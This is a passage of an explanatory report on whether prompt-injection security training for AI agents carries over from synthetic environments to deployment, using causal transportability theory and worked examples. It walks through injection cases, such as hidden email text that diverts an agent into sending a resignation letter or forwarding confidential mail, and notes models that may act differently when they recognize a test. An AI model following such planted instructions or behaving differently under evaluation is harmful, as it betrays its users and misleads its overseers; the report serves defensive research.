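# Whether agent security training carries over from synthetic environments to deployment

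## What agent security training is and what it means for it to carry over

Agent security training further trains a language model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in the material it reads. The model works as an agent, carrying out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system, and reading what they return. Much of the training takes place in synthetic environments, where a program or another language model has written the tools, data, tasks and attacks. Developers then release the agent onto real websites and into real mailboxes, where the pages, tools and attackers are different. The training carries over if it still protects the agent there. Whether it does is a question about cause and effect, which is easily confused with the simpler question of how often attacks on the trained agent succeed.

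### How an injection diverts an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example attack on the company's own browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this task, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions in it, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. The attacker only needs to be able to email the user, and doesn't need a password or a flaw in the browser.

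Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a variant that is harder to notice. A user wants an agent to reply to meeting requests, and an email supposedly from a vendor contains white text, invisible to a person, that tells the agent to forward messages containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Criminals have begun to try similar attacks. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

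According to the standard diagnosis, stated in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the attack works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as text in the same context. The agent cannot protect itself by ignoring everything strangers write, because a web page also holds the values and controls that the task requires, as *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The agent has to use the page's data without following instructions in the page, and both often appear in the same paragraph.

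### How developers train against it

The simplest method is imitation. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from clean runs in which an expert agent completes a task. A language model invents a malicious task that the available tools could carry out, and a template turns it into an injection, which is inserted into one of the run's tool outputs. The expert's original actions remain the training target, so the model being trained learns to continue as the expert did without the attack.

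Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same input, which contains an injected instruction. One response follows the legitimate instruction and the other follows the injected one, and the model is trained to favor the first. SecAlign, a defense that Hashmi and colleagues describe, works this way.

In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and receives a score at the end. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a score for completing the attacker's task from a score for completing the user's. A run that finishes the user's task and ignores the injection earns 1. A run that completes both tasks earns 0, as does a run in which the agent does nothing, so the agent can't earn a high reward by refusing to work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle at OpenAI, with a second model that learns to attack while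 the defending models learn to resist.

The most obvious reason to train agents in invented environments is cost. Somebody has to build and maintain a working website for every new web task, unless a model can stand in for the site. Hashmi and colleagues use a "world model" that predicts the next page from the agent's last action. Invented environments are also safer, because an agent in training fails often, and a failure in a live mailbox would leak somebody's emails. Wallace and colleagues instead train their attacker to go after simulated private data. They also argue that training needs a large collection of attacks, because models quickly overfit to the patterns in a small one and stay vulnerable to an attacker who changes tactics. To produce more attacks, they take the ordinary tasks on which OpenAI already trains its models and let the attacker edit one tool response or a few unprivileged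 files.

The last reason for using synthetic environments is that a program can check the outcome. A synthetic mailbox is a data structure, so a short program can inspect it after the run and determine whether the agent sent the resignation letter. Reinforcement learning requires many thousands of these checks.

Each of these conveniences makes the environment differ from real use in some way. The simulated page may be tidier than a real one, the attacks may repeat patterns typical of the model that wrote them, and a check on the final state of a mailbox may miss harm that left no trace there. Mou and colleagues therefore describe their environments as a tool for reproducible stress tests and do not treat the results as a direct estimate of risk in production.

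### AgentDojo, the common yardstick

Researchers needed a test environment that nobody had generated for training, and they most often use *AgentDojo*. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed its tasks by hand in four domains: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and banking. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarizing the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same domain gives 240 cases in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking, or 629 in all. The environment is not entirely hand-built, because language models helped write the dummy emails and files, which the team then inspected.

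A program judges each task by comparing the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

They report three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Keeping these separate matters because an agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no user tasks.

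Reports of an attack success rate should also state how many attempts the attacker had. AgentDojo's basic test allows one wording per case. Letting the attacker use the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by 10% over the strongest single wording. The 2024 scores come from models that are long out of date, but the benchmark's design and three measures remain in use.

### What a low attack rate leaves open

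The causal question is how much security training changes the attack success rate in deployment. This rate is the share of runs containing an attack in which the attack succeeds. The effect of the training is the trained agent's rate in deployment minus the rate the same agent would have had there without the training, with the same users, tools, safeguards and attackers.

A low rate after training is only one of the two numbers in that subtraction. For example, The Decoder recently reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence about how Opus 5 fares on the test, but much weaker evidence about security training, because successive models differ in many other ways, any of which could account for part of the drop.

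An agent can have a low attack success rate simply because the attacks are weak. Mou and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same set of tasks with six different wordings of the planted attack, one attack per run, and the success rate ranged from 1.18% with the weakest wording to 59.14% with the most effective. A study that used only the weakest wording would have found the agent almost immune without any special training. The number of attempts and the type of task affect the rate just as much. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that when the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, the rate was 0% across 200 attempts.

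The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and further safeguards, can also lower the success rate of attacks. With an attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards switched on. Those safeguards may help a user more than the training does, but their effect is separate from the effect of training.

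A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. They attributed this to weak models often failing at the attacker's task even after the injection had diverted them. Training that damaged an agent's general ability could therefore look like a security success, so reports should give benign utility alongside every attack success rate.

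General skill is the subtlest of these confusions. Hashmi and colleagues trained a small web agent first on ordinary tasks and then on tasks with attacks. They measured how often it completed the user's task when an attacker could insert one injection per run. The share rose from 48% to about 54% during the attack-free stage and to 57% during the attacked stage, so a more capable agent is apparently also better at finishing its task under attack. The smaller gain in the second stage does not mean that the attacks in training contributed little. When the researchers left out the attack-free stage, the final agent's completion rate under attack was only 0.44 points lower, so the two stages overlap in what they teach. Comparing the trained agent with the original model therefore measures the combined effect of general practice and exposure to attacks. Isolating the effect of exposure requires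 a second copy of the model, trained for the same amount on the same tasks without the injections.

### Causal graphs and the do-notation

A causal graph makes such comparisons precise. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X while holding the other variables fixed can change Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence.

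Let T stand for security training (1 if the agent has had it, 0 if not) and Y for attack success (1 if the attack works, 0 if not). The arrow T → Y is the effect under study. The developer's security budget, B, affects both T and Y, because a developer with a larger budget is more likely to pay for the training (B → T) and for monitoring and tight permissions (B → Y). Suppose a survey of agents on the market finds that attacks succeed less often against the trained ones. The survey compares P(Y = 1 | T = 1), the probability of a successful attack among agents that happen to have had the training, with P(Y = 1 | T = 0), the probability among those that have not. Part of the gap is due to B and would exist even if the training had no effect.

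The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(T = 1) for the case in which somebody sets T to 1, whatever its value would otherwise have been. *Causality, mediation and time* explains the operation in his terms as surgery on the graph: delete every arrow that points into T and leave everything else as it was. Here the arrow B → T disappears, and budget no longer has anything to do with which agents get trained. The effect of the training is then

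P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)),

and it is negative when the training helps. The quantity of interest is this expression with both probabilities referring to attacked runs in deployment.

This intervention is unusually easy to carry out in a laboratory, because a developer can copy a model, train one copy and test both on the same tasks under attack. Training involves chance, however, so a second training run might turn out differently. Hashmi and colleagues, for instance, repeated their evaluation up to three times on one trained model, so the spread they report does not include variation between training runs.

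The effect of training is harder to measure in deployment, because developers have little reason to release an untrained copy of the agent for comparison. Suppose training cuts attack success from 40% to 10% in the laboratory, and the trained agent also shows a 10% rate in deployment. Training could still have had a much smaller effect in deployment. If attacks there are crude and would have succeeded against the untrained agent only 12% of the time, training lowered the rate by only 2 points, compared with 30 in the laboratory. "The same effect" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the same drop in percentage points or the same proportional reduction. From a starting rate of 12%, a 30-point drop is impossible, but a fourfold reduction, to 3%, is possible. A claim that robustness carries over has to specify which of the two is supposed to stay constant.

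### Source, target and two sorts of validity

The source is the setting in which researchers measured an effect, and the target is the setting in which someone wants to know it. A study has internal validity to the extent that its conclusion is true of the source, and external validity to the extent that the conclusion holds beyond the study's conditions. Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a test that cuts the agent off after a fixed amount of text. The cutoff undermines internal validity if the test is supposed to measure the agent's general ability. If the test is supposed to measure only how the agent performs within that limit, the score is valid, and the problem arises only when someone applies it to an agent with a higher limit.

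*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts a textbook definition of external validity as whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For security training, the persons are the users, the attackers and the model being trained. The settings are the tools, the sites and the harness. The treatment varies whenever a developer changes the training recipe. Outcomes also vary, because a program's verdict that an injection succeeded is different from money leaving an account. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that a 0.10 change in benchmark accuracy is not a 0.10 change in the probability of a defect or in a client's loss.

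Realism alone is a poor guide to whether training will carry over. It matters more whether the source and the target differ in something the training's effect depends on, and anyone who claims that the training carries over has to show that they don't. A crude mock-up of a web page does no harm if the effect doesn't depend on how pages look, while even a meticulous copy of a corporate mailbox can mislead badly if all the attacks in it share one phrasing and the agent has learned that phrasing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that, for open-ended systems, writing down a probability distribution over possible inputs does not establish that future inputs will follow it.

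Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study the case where researchers can run an experiment in one population but can only observe another. A developer is in much the same position after attacking a trained and an untrained copy of an agent in the laboratory, then observing only the trained copy in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim mark the suspected differences between the two settings on a causal graph, called a selection diagram, and then determine whether the effect measured in the laboratory and data from the target setting are enough to calculate the effect there.

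## The theory of transporting causal effects between settings

Suppose a laboratory experiment finds that security training cuts attack success by 12 percentage points. In half of the attacked runs, the injection appeared in free text, such as an email, and in the other half it appeared in a structured record, such as a database row. In deployment, only a tenth of attacked runs involve free text. Adjusting the 12-point estimate for this difference takes simple arithmetic, but the result is correct only under certain assumptions about why the mix of formats differs between the two settings and what else differs with it.

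Older writing on external validity mostly lists threats, or reasons a result might not hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim instead looked for assumptions that, if true, permit the transfer. They suspect that researchers prefer to list threats because citing one looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

### Structural causal models and d-separation

A structural causal model has observed variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. It also has one function for each observed variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and its background variable. In the example, the function for attack success might be

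y = f(x, z, u).

The variable x indicates whether the agent had the training (the T of the previous section), z is the format of the tool output, and u covers everything else, including the wording of the attack and the randomness in the model's sampling. Each function represents a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. The operation do(X = 1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1. The causal graph shows only which variables enter which function, so the theory works without any assumption about the functions' shape. A dashed double-headed arrow between two variables stands for a hidden common cause.

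The graph also shows which variables can carry information about each other, through a rule called d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of known variables blocks a path if one of the path's arrows starts at a variable in the set. In U → Z → X → Y, for instance, knowing Z makes U uninformative about Y. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable, called a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set in every model with this graph.

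Learning the value of a collider, a variable affected by two others, can make those two variables dependent even if they were independent before. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if we know that at least one coin came up tails, seeing heads on the first tells us that the second is tails.

### Selection diagrams

To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim assume that both have the same causal graph. They turn this graph into a selection diagram by adding a selection node, S, pointing at each variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings, either in its function or in the distribution of its background variable. Changing the value of S represents moving from the source setting to the target.

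An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism producing that variable may differ between the two settings. As in any causal graph, leaving out an arrow is the stronger claim, because omitting S → Y assumes that the mechanism producing Y is the same in both settings. In the example, a diagram with S → Z and no S → Y allows tool outputs to differ in format between laboratory and deployment. It also assumes that an attack in free text is as likely to succeed against a trained agent in deployment as in the laboratory, and likewise for an untrained agent. This assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the agents, tools and attackers, since the diagram provides no evidence for it. Anyone who doubts it can add the arrow, but each added arrow may rule out a transfer that was otherwise justified, and with a selection node on every variable the source experiment is of no use.

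Let P denote probabilities in the source and P* those in the target. Given the diagram, the effect P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if observations of the source, experiments in the source, and observations of the target together determine its value. This means that any two pairs of source and target models that fit the diagram and agree on all these data must also agree on the effect. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it does not address sampling error.

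### Direct transport

In the simplest case the effect is the same in both settings:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

S marks the differences between the two settings. The effect of the training, X, on the outcome, Y, is the same in both if no open path leads from S to Y after one deletes the arrows into X and conditions on X. This is true, for example, when S points only at X, meaning that the settings differ only in what determines which agents get trained. Security-conscious companies may be more likely to buy the training in one setting than in the other, but an experimenter who decides which copy of the agent to train removes that difference.

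Direct transport can also be valid when the settings differ in a way that looks worrying. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York. Language skills differ between the cities only because New Yorkers acquire them at a younger age. The age distributions are identical, and language skills don't affect the treatment or the outcome, so the Los Angeles result applies in New York without correction.

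### Reweighting by a covariate

Now suppose that New Yorkers are older, and that age changes how people respond to the treatment. The Los Angeles trial has measured the effect in each age group, Z = z. The formula for New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The derivation starts by splitting New York by age, which gives the sum over z of P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)). Treatment cannot alter anyone's age, so the weight P*(z | do(x)) is simply P*(z), the share of New Yorkers in that age group. If age and treatment together block every path from S to Y, again with the arrows into X deleted, each age group responds in New York as it did in Los Angeles, so P can replace P* in the first factor. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of covariates with this blocking property S-admissible. Demographers have used the same arithmetic, called standardization, for about a century, and the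 theory adds a test of when it is valid.

The invented example works the same way. Suppose the laboratory found these attack success rates, with one attempt per run:

| Attacked runs | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Structured output | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
| Source: half free text | 25% | 13% | 12 points |
| Target: one-tenth free text | 13% | 7.4% | 5.6 points |

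The last row applies the formula to each agent. The untrained agent gets 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, and the trained agent gets 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4. The training works as well on each format as it did in the laboratory, but the overall benefit is less than half as large. The weights must describe attacked runs because the effect concerns those runs. If attackers favor email, the share of free text across all of the agent's work would be the wrong weight.

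The blocking condition can fail when a hidden variable affects both format and attack success. Suppose badly maintained websites tend to return free text and also attract more skilled attackers. Upkeep, U, then affects both format, Z, and attack success, Y, which makes format a collider on the path S → Z ← U → Y. Sorting the runs by format opens this path. Where free text is rare, the sites that still return it may be the worst maintained ones, so an agent reading free text there would face more skilled attackers than it did in the laboratory.

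Reweighting by a proxy for the real covariate can also give a wrong estimate. Suppose the developer recorded which tool the agent used but not the format of the tool's output. In the laboratory, half the attacked runs used an email tool, which returned free text 90% of the time, and half used other tools, which returned it 10% of the time. The measured reductions are then 18.4 points for email and 5.6 for the rest. In deployment, half the runs again use email, but only 20% of emails arrive as free text and the other tools return none. Reweighting by tool predicts a reduction of 12 points because the mix of tools hasn't changed, but the true reduction is 5.6 points.

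### A covariate that the treatment changes

Some covariates respond to the treatment. In medicine, a drug may act on a disease partly through a biological marker such as cholesterol, and patients in the target may respond to the drug with a different change in the marker. The marker's distribution then depends on who took the drug, so the weights must as well:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

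This formula is valid under two conditions. First, the marker must be S-admissible, which rules out a hidden common cause of the marker and the outcome. Second, the treatment and the marker must have no common cause in the target, so that the marker levels observed among people who took the drug match the levels that giving them the drug would produce. Hidden common causes of the treatment and the outcome do not invalidate the formula.

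Security training could plausibly teach an agent to query a database where the untrained agent would open emails. If, in deployment, the untrained agent would encounter the injection in free text in 30% of attacked runs and the trained agent in 10%, the predicted rates are 19% and 7.4%. Training then lowers the predicted rate by 11.6 points, and about half of that reduction comes from changing what the agent reads.

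A developer who releases only the trained agent can observe P*(z | x = 1) but has no untrained runs from which to estimate P*(z | x = 0). Pearl and Bareinboim mention one remedy, a second experiment in the target that measures only the treatment's effect on the covariate. For an agent, this could mean running an untrained copy on a sample of deployment tasks and logging what it reads. The formula seems to have had little use in medicine. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues knew of no published case with a convincing argument that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for covariates the treatment had changed (*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, 2019).

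### An effect that no formula can transport

In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) identify the smallest diagram in which transport is impossible. In this diagram, X affects Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and S points at Y. The market survey in the previous section fits this diagram if nobody records the developers' security budgets and the mechanism behind attack success may differ between laboratory and market.

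The proof uses two models that produce the same available data but give different values for the effect. Every variable is 0 or 1, U is a fair coin toss, and X equals U unless someone intervenes. In the source, both models set Y to 1 exactly when X and U differ, so no observation or experiment there can distinguish them.

In the target, the first model sets Y to 1 exactly when X and U are equal, while the second always sets Y to 1. Without intervention, X always equals U in the target, so Y is always 1 under both models. An intervention that sets X to 1 breaks the link between X and U. Y is then 1 only half the time under the first model, but still always 1 under the second. Because the same data fit both models, no formula can determine the effect of the intervention from those data.

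The proof depends on the hidden cause. Without it, P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x), so the effect could be estimated from the target's own observations and the laboratory experiment would be unnecessary. This would require both treated and untreated cases in the target. Transport also fails when the selection node S points at an intermediate variable between X and Y that shares a hidden cause with X, even if S doesn't point at Y.

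### The general algorithm

For larger diagrams, Pearl's do-calculus gives three rules for rewriting causal expressions. Depending on which variables are d-separated, the rules let us add or drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, or add or drop an intervention. To transport an effect, we rewrite it until no term contains both S and the do-operator. We can then estimate the terms without S from the source experiments and the terms without the do-operator from observations of the target.

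The rules come with no set order of application, so Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm. It groups variables linked by hidden common causes and splits the target effect into one factor per group. It then checks whether the source experiments or the target's observations can supply each factor. If neither can, the algorithm stops at a structure called an s-hedge, a generalization of the small diagram above. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it or for any part of it. The algorithm is therefore complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it fails, two models fit the same data but give different values for the effect.

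The algorithm's failure to transport an effect still depends on what is assumed. The theory allows any variable to change the effect of any other in any way. A researcher willing to assume more, such as that two influences add together or that training never makes an attack more likely to succeed, can sometimes transport an effect that the algorithm cannot.

The formulas also help in planning a study. For one diagram with two selection nodes, Pearl and Bareinboim derive

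P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t).

In the target, this requires measuring only the distribution of T and the relation between W and Z. Two other variables in the diagram do not need to be measured anywhere.

The original theory assumes that researchers can experiment on every variable in the source. *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables* (2013) extended it to sources where they can experiment on only some. Other extensions combine several sources. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, objected that conventional meta-analysis, which takes weighted averages of studies, amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas." His alternative takes from each study only the part that it shares with the target. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) works through a case in which one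 source supplies observations of one mechanism and a second supplies experiments on others, although neither resembles the target as a whole. Two flawed test environments for agents might complement each other in this way if one had realistic tools and the other realistic attacks, but averaging their headline results would lose that benefit.

### Conditions that never occurred in the source

Every reweighting formula needs the source result for each value of the covariate that occurs in the target. If the laboratory never showed the agent a screenshot, P(y | do(x), z = screenshot) is undefined in the source, because it conditions on an event of probability zero. The target then lies partly outside the source's support. Even a correct diagram doesn't solve this problem, since we can use it to establish that both settings share a mechanism, but not to learn how that mechanism behaves on untested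 inputs.

The smaller the untested share of deployment, the less uncertain the overall effect. Suppose deployment consists of 10% free text, 80% structured output and 10% screenshots, and that training was tested only on the first two, where it reduced attack success by 20 and 4 points. Those two formats contribute 0.1 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points to the overall reduction. On screenshots, the training could in principle do anything from preventing every attack to causing every attack, which adds between −10 and +10 points. The overall reduction is therefore between −4.8 and 15.2 points, or between 5.2 and 15.2 if we assume that the training never does harm. Any more precise estimate relies on a guess that screenshots resemble one of the tested formats.

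With a few screenshots in the laboratory data, this would be an ordinary small-sample problem that more runs could solve, but more runs without screenshots would not help. The categories of "format" also have to be narrow enough to show such gaps. If "free text" covers both a two-line email and a forty-page contract, and the laboratory used only short emails, the data lack support for long contracts, and the shared label makes this hard to see.

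### Points or proportions

Reweighting can't help when the attack success rate against the untrained agent differs between settings even within the same format. The prediction then depends on whether the ratio or the difference between the trained and untrained rates stays constant, the choice raised in the previous section. If training cut attack success from 40% to 20% in the laboratory and the untrained rate in deployment is 10%, a constant ratio gives 5%, a constant odds ratio gives 4%, and a constant difference gives −10%, which is impossible. The share of attacks that fail rose from 60% to 80% in the laboratory, and applying that ratio in deployment gives a failure rate of 120%, which is also impossible.

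Huitfeldt and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the effect is the same." It can mean that a chosen measure, such as the ratio, is the same in both settings within each level of the covariates. It can also mean that the treated outcomes match across settings and the untreated outcomes do too, which they call homogeneity in distribution. Homogeneity in distribution guarantees that every standard measure carries over, and the blocking condition behind reweighting implies it. Keeping one measure constant requires adjusting only for variables that change the effect on that scale, but homogeneity in distribution requires adjusting for every cause of the outcome that differs between the settings. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this often implausible outside studies where the researchers decided who was sampled.

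They illustrate this drawback with a trial of homeopathy that finds no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ in another population, a selection diagram must have an arrow from S to the outcome, and the method can't predict even that homeopathy will have no effect there. Most readers would readily make that prediction, but they would be relying on an assumption about the effect itself that selection diagrams can't express.

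Choosing a scale is still an assumption, but an account of how the training works can support it. Let G be the share of attacks successful against the untrained agent that still succeed against the trained one. If training never turns a failing attack into a successful one, the trained rate is G times the untrained rate. A laboratory fall from 40% to 20% gives G = 0.5, and if G is the same in deployment, an untrained rate of 10% there falls to 5%. G might well be the same if the training teaches the agent to recognize certain wordings, and those wordings make up the same proportion of otherwise successful attacks in both settings. If real attackers avoid the wordings used in training, G moves toward 1, where training has no benefit. The ratio is therefore a better default than the difference for a treatment meant to prevent something, as Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend, but the argument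 for it depends on how attackers behave.

### Does anyone know the diagram?

The most serious objection to the theory is that it requires knowledge researchers seldom have. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that the analyst must already know, at least qualitatively, where the two settings may differ, and that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one setting. Data cannot fully replace this knowledge. In the language-skills example, the same observed distributions fit both a diagram that requires reweighting and one that does not.

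Data can refute some diagrams, however. The worked example predicts a 7.4% success rate against the trained agent in deployment. If careful measurement there found 15%, and chance could not explain the gap, at least one assumption would have to be wrong. Finding 7.4% would be weaker evidence for the diagram, because the untrained rate, which nobody observed, could still differ from the predicted 13%. Pearl and Bareinboim defend diagrams on the grounds that anyone who moves a result between settings relies on such assumptions anyway, and a diagram at least exposes them to criticism. That is a good reason to draw one, but the assumptions could still be false.

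A more practical response is sensitivity analysis, which measures how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (2023) lets the assumption of equal outcomes fail by up to a chosen amount and calculates bounds on the effect in the target. When the source is a randomized experiment, the sign of the effect can change once that amount reaches half of the predicted effect, because the errors can push the treated and untreated rates in opposite directions. In the worked example, the formula predicted deployment rates of 13% and 7.4%, so the threshold is 2.8 points. Errors of that size could mean the true rate was 10.2% for both agents, in which case the training would have no effect in deployment. Whether a 2.8-point error is likely depends on the agents and attackers, but that is easier to discuss than whether two mechanisms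 are exactly equal.

When the diagram rules out an exact answer, partial transportability gives a range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines an effect as partially transportable if the data confine it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1 that holds in every set of models that fits the diagram. In the two-model proof above, half of the target already has X = 1, and all of that half has Y = 1. The data don't show what Y would be for the other half under X = 1, so P*(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.5 and 1. One of the proof's models gives 0.5 and the other gives 1, so the interval cannot be narrower.

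Such bounds are possible even without data from the target. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) derives tight bounds for a simple prediction problem in which exact transport fails even though the function producing Y is the same in both settings. Once there is enough data from the target to estimate the effect directly, the bounds are no longer needed, so they are mainly useful before a release or soon after it. They also assume that the diagram is correct, so they help when the diagram doesn't determine the effect, but not when the diagram itself is in doubt.

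In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) go somewhat further by considering how much mechanisms may change as well as which ones. They look for a single map that turns the source's behavior under every intervention of interest into the target's. When no exact map exists, they find one that performs well against the worst target within a chosen radius of the source. From the map's remaining error, they calculate an interval that contains the true answer for every target within that radius.

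The method was tested on a simulated version of the small diagram that blocks transport, with a radius of 0.2. When the direction and size of the shift were specified in advance, the tighter of the method's two types of interval contained both true values in all five repetitions. Without this information, the interval ended at 1.72 and missed one of the true values, 1.80.

Felekis and colleagues used measurements from urban streams to predict how tree cover would affect dissolved oxygen in Fanno Creek, a stream outside the source data. They tried to choose the radius that best matched ordinary observations of the creek. This was 0.2, the smallest positive radius they tried, and at that radius the tighter interval contained none of the true values. It contained all of them only at radii of 2 or more. Observations of the target can therefore favor a radius that is too small, which leads to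 false confidence. In that case the radius has to come from outside knowledge, as the diagram does.

The method also assumes linear relationships, which are a poor fit for a yes-or-no outcome such as attack success. It requires the causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that may have shifted. For agents, someone still has to make that list by comparing each mechanism in the synthetic environments with its counterpart in deployment.

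## A causal diagram of security training and the differences that break transfer

Engineers who train self-driving cars already make such lists, with a simulator as the source and the road as the target. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of causal methods for learning agents, describes how selection diagrams can be used to do this. A car's position and speed respond to steering in much the same way in the simulator as on the road, so engineers can learn that relationship mostly in the simulator. Camera images look different on a real road, so the part of the system that interprets them needs real driving data, and engineers can save their scarce road time for collecting it.

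Other researchers have used selection diagrams to obtain guarantees. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) bounds how badly a classifier could perform in a target setting when no data from that setting is available. It also warns that choosing the classifier with the lowest error in the source can lead to arbitrarily high error in the target. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* uses data from related environments to help a learner in a new one make fewer serious mistakes while it looks for the best action.

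The closest precedent comes from interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, where researchers also change a language model and hope the change holds on new inputs. They may edit the weights to replace a stored fact, or steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, for example to make it refuse more often. Edits can revert when someone paraphrases the question, and steering can be too strong or too weak on unfamiliar inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that failures of model editing follow predictably from unexamined transportability assumptions.

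Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example. If researchers replace the activations at one layer and the model then refuses, they have shown that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that it would work against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's rules. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports, though that count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes." They leave open whether transportability criteria could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. The same question arises for security training, where the intervention is a whole training run.

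### Drawing the diagram

The selection diagram of security training below is original to this report. It follows Pearl and Bareinboim's rules, but the choice of variables and arrows is a matter of judgment, and someone who knows a particular deployment well might draw it differently.

The diagram starts with the effect of security training on attack success (X → Y). The user's task comes with a workflow, W, which includes the agent's tools, the data behind them and the number of steps. The attacker chooses A, the wording and goal of the attack. W and A determine Z, the location of the injection and the format of the text around it. An injection works only if the agent reads it, and E records whether the agent does. The harness, H, controls how tool outputs reach the model and which actions need approval. R records whether the model recognizes that it is in a test, which may change its behavior.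 A program, a person or another model then records a verdict, J, which may differ from Y.

The base model is part of the function that determines Y from the other variables, not a variable itself, so changing the base model adds an arrow S → Y.

The graph includes the arrow X → A because attackers in deployment can respond to training. Pearl and Bareinboim normally assume that the source and target share one graph. When the two graphs differ, an analyst can start from the target's graph and add selection nodes where the source differs. Here, a selection node on A shows that this mechanism works differently in the laboratory, where most tests use static attacks that cannot respond to training.

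| Variable | Arrows into it | If its mechanism differs in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| X: security training | None in an experiment | Transfer is direct |
| W: workflow | None | Reweight |
| H: harness | None | Reweight among tested harnesses; an untested one needs a new experiment |
| A: attack wording and goal | X, W, H | Reweight, with separate weights for trained and untrained agents |
| Z: location and format | W, A | Reweight |
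| E: agent reads the injection | X, W, H, Z | Reweight, with logs from both copies of the agent |
| R: model recognizes a test | X, W, H, A, Z | Usually fails without new runs, because R is hard to observe |
| Y: agent does what the attacker wanted | X, W, H, A, Z, E, R | New experiment |
| J: recorded verdict | Y and the rest of the run | New human labels |

Each entry in the last column assumes that the mechanisms in all other rows are the same in both settings. Reweighting also requires that someone has measured the variable and that the laboratory covered the values that occur in deployment.

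The diagram omits two arrows that might exist. Users might give a trained agent riskier tasks (X → W), and developers might drop approval steps because training seems to make them unnecessary (X → H). In either case, trained and untrained agents would also need separate weights for workflow or harness. The diagram also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is false for some attackers, as shown below.

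### Evidence for the arrows

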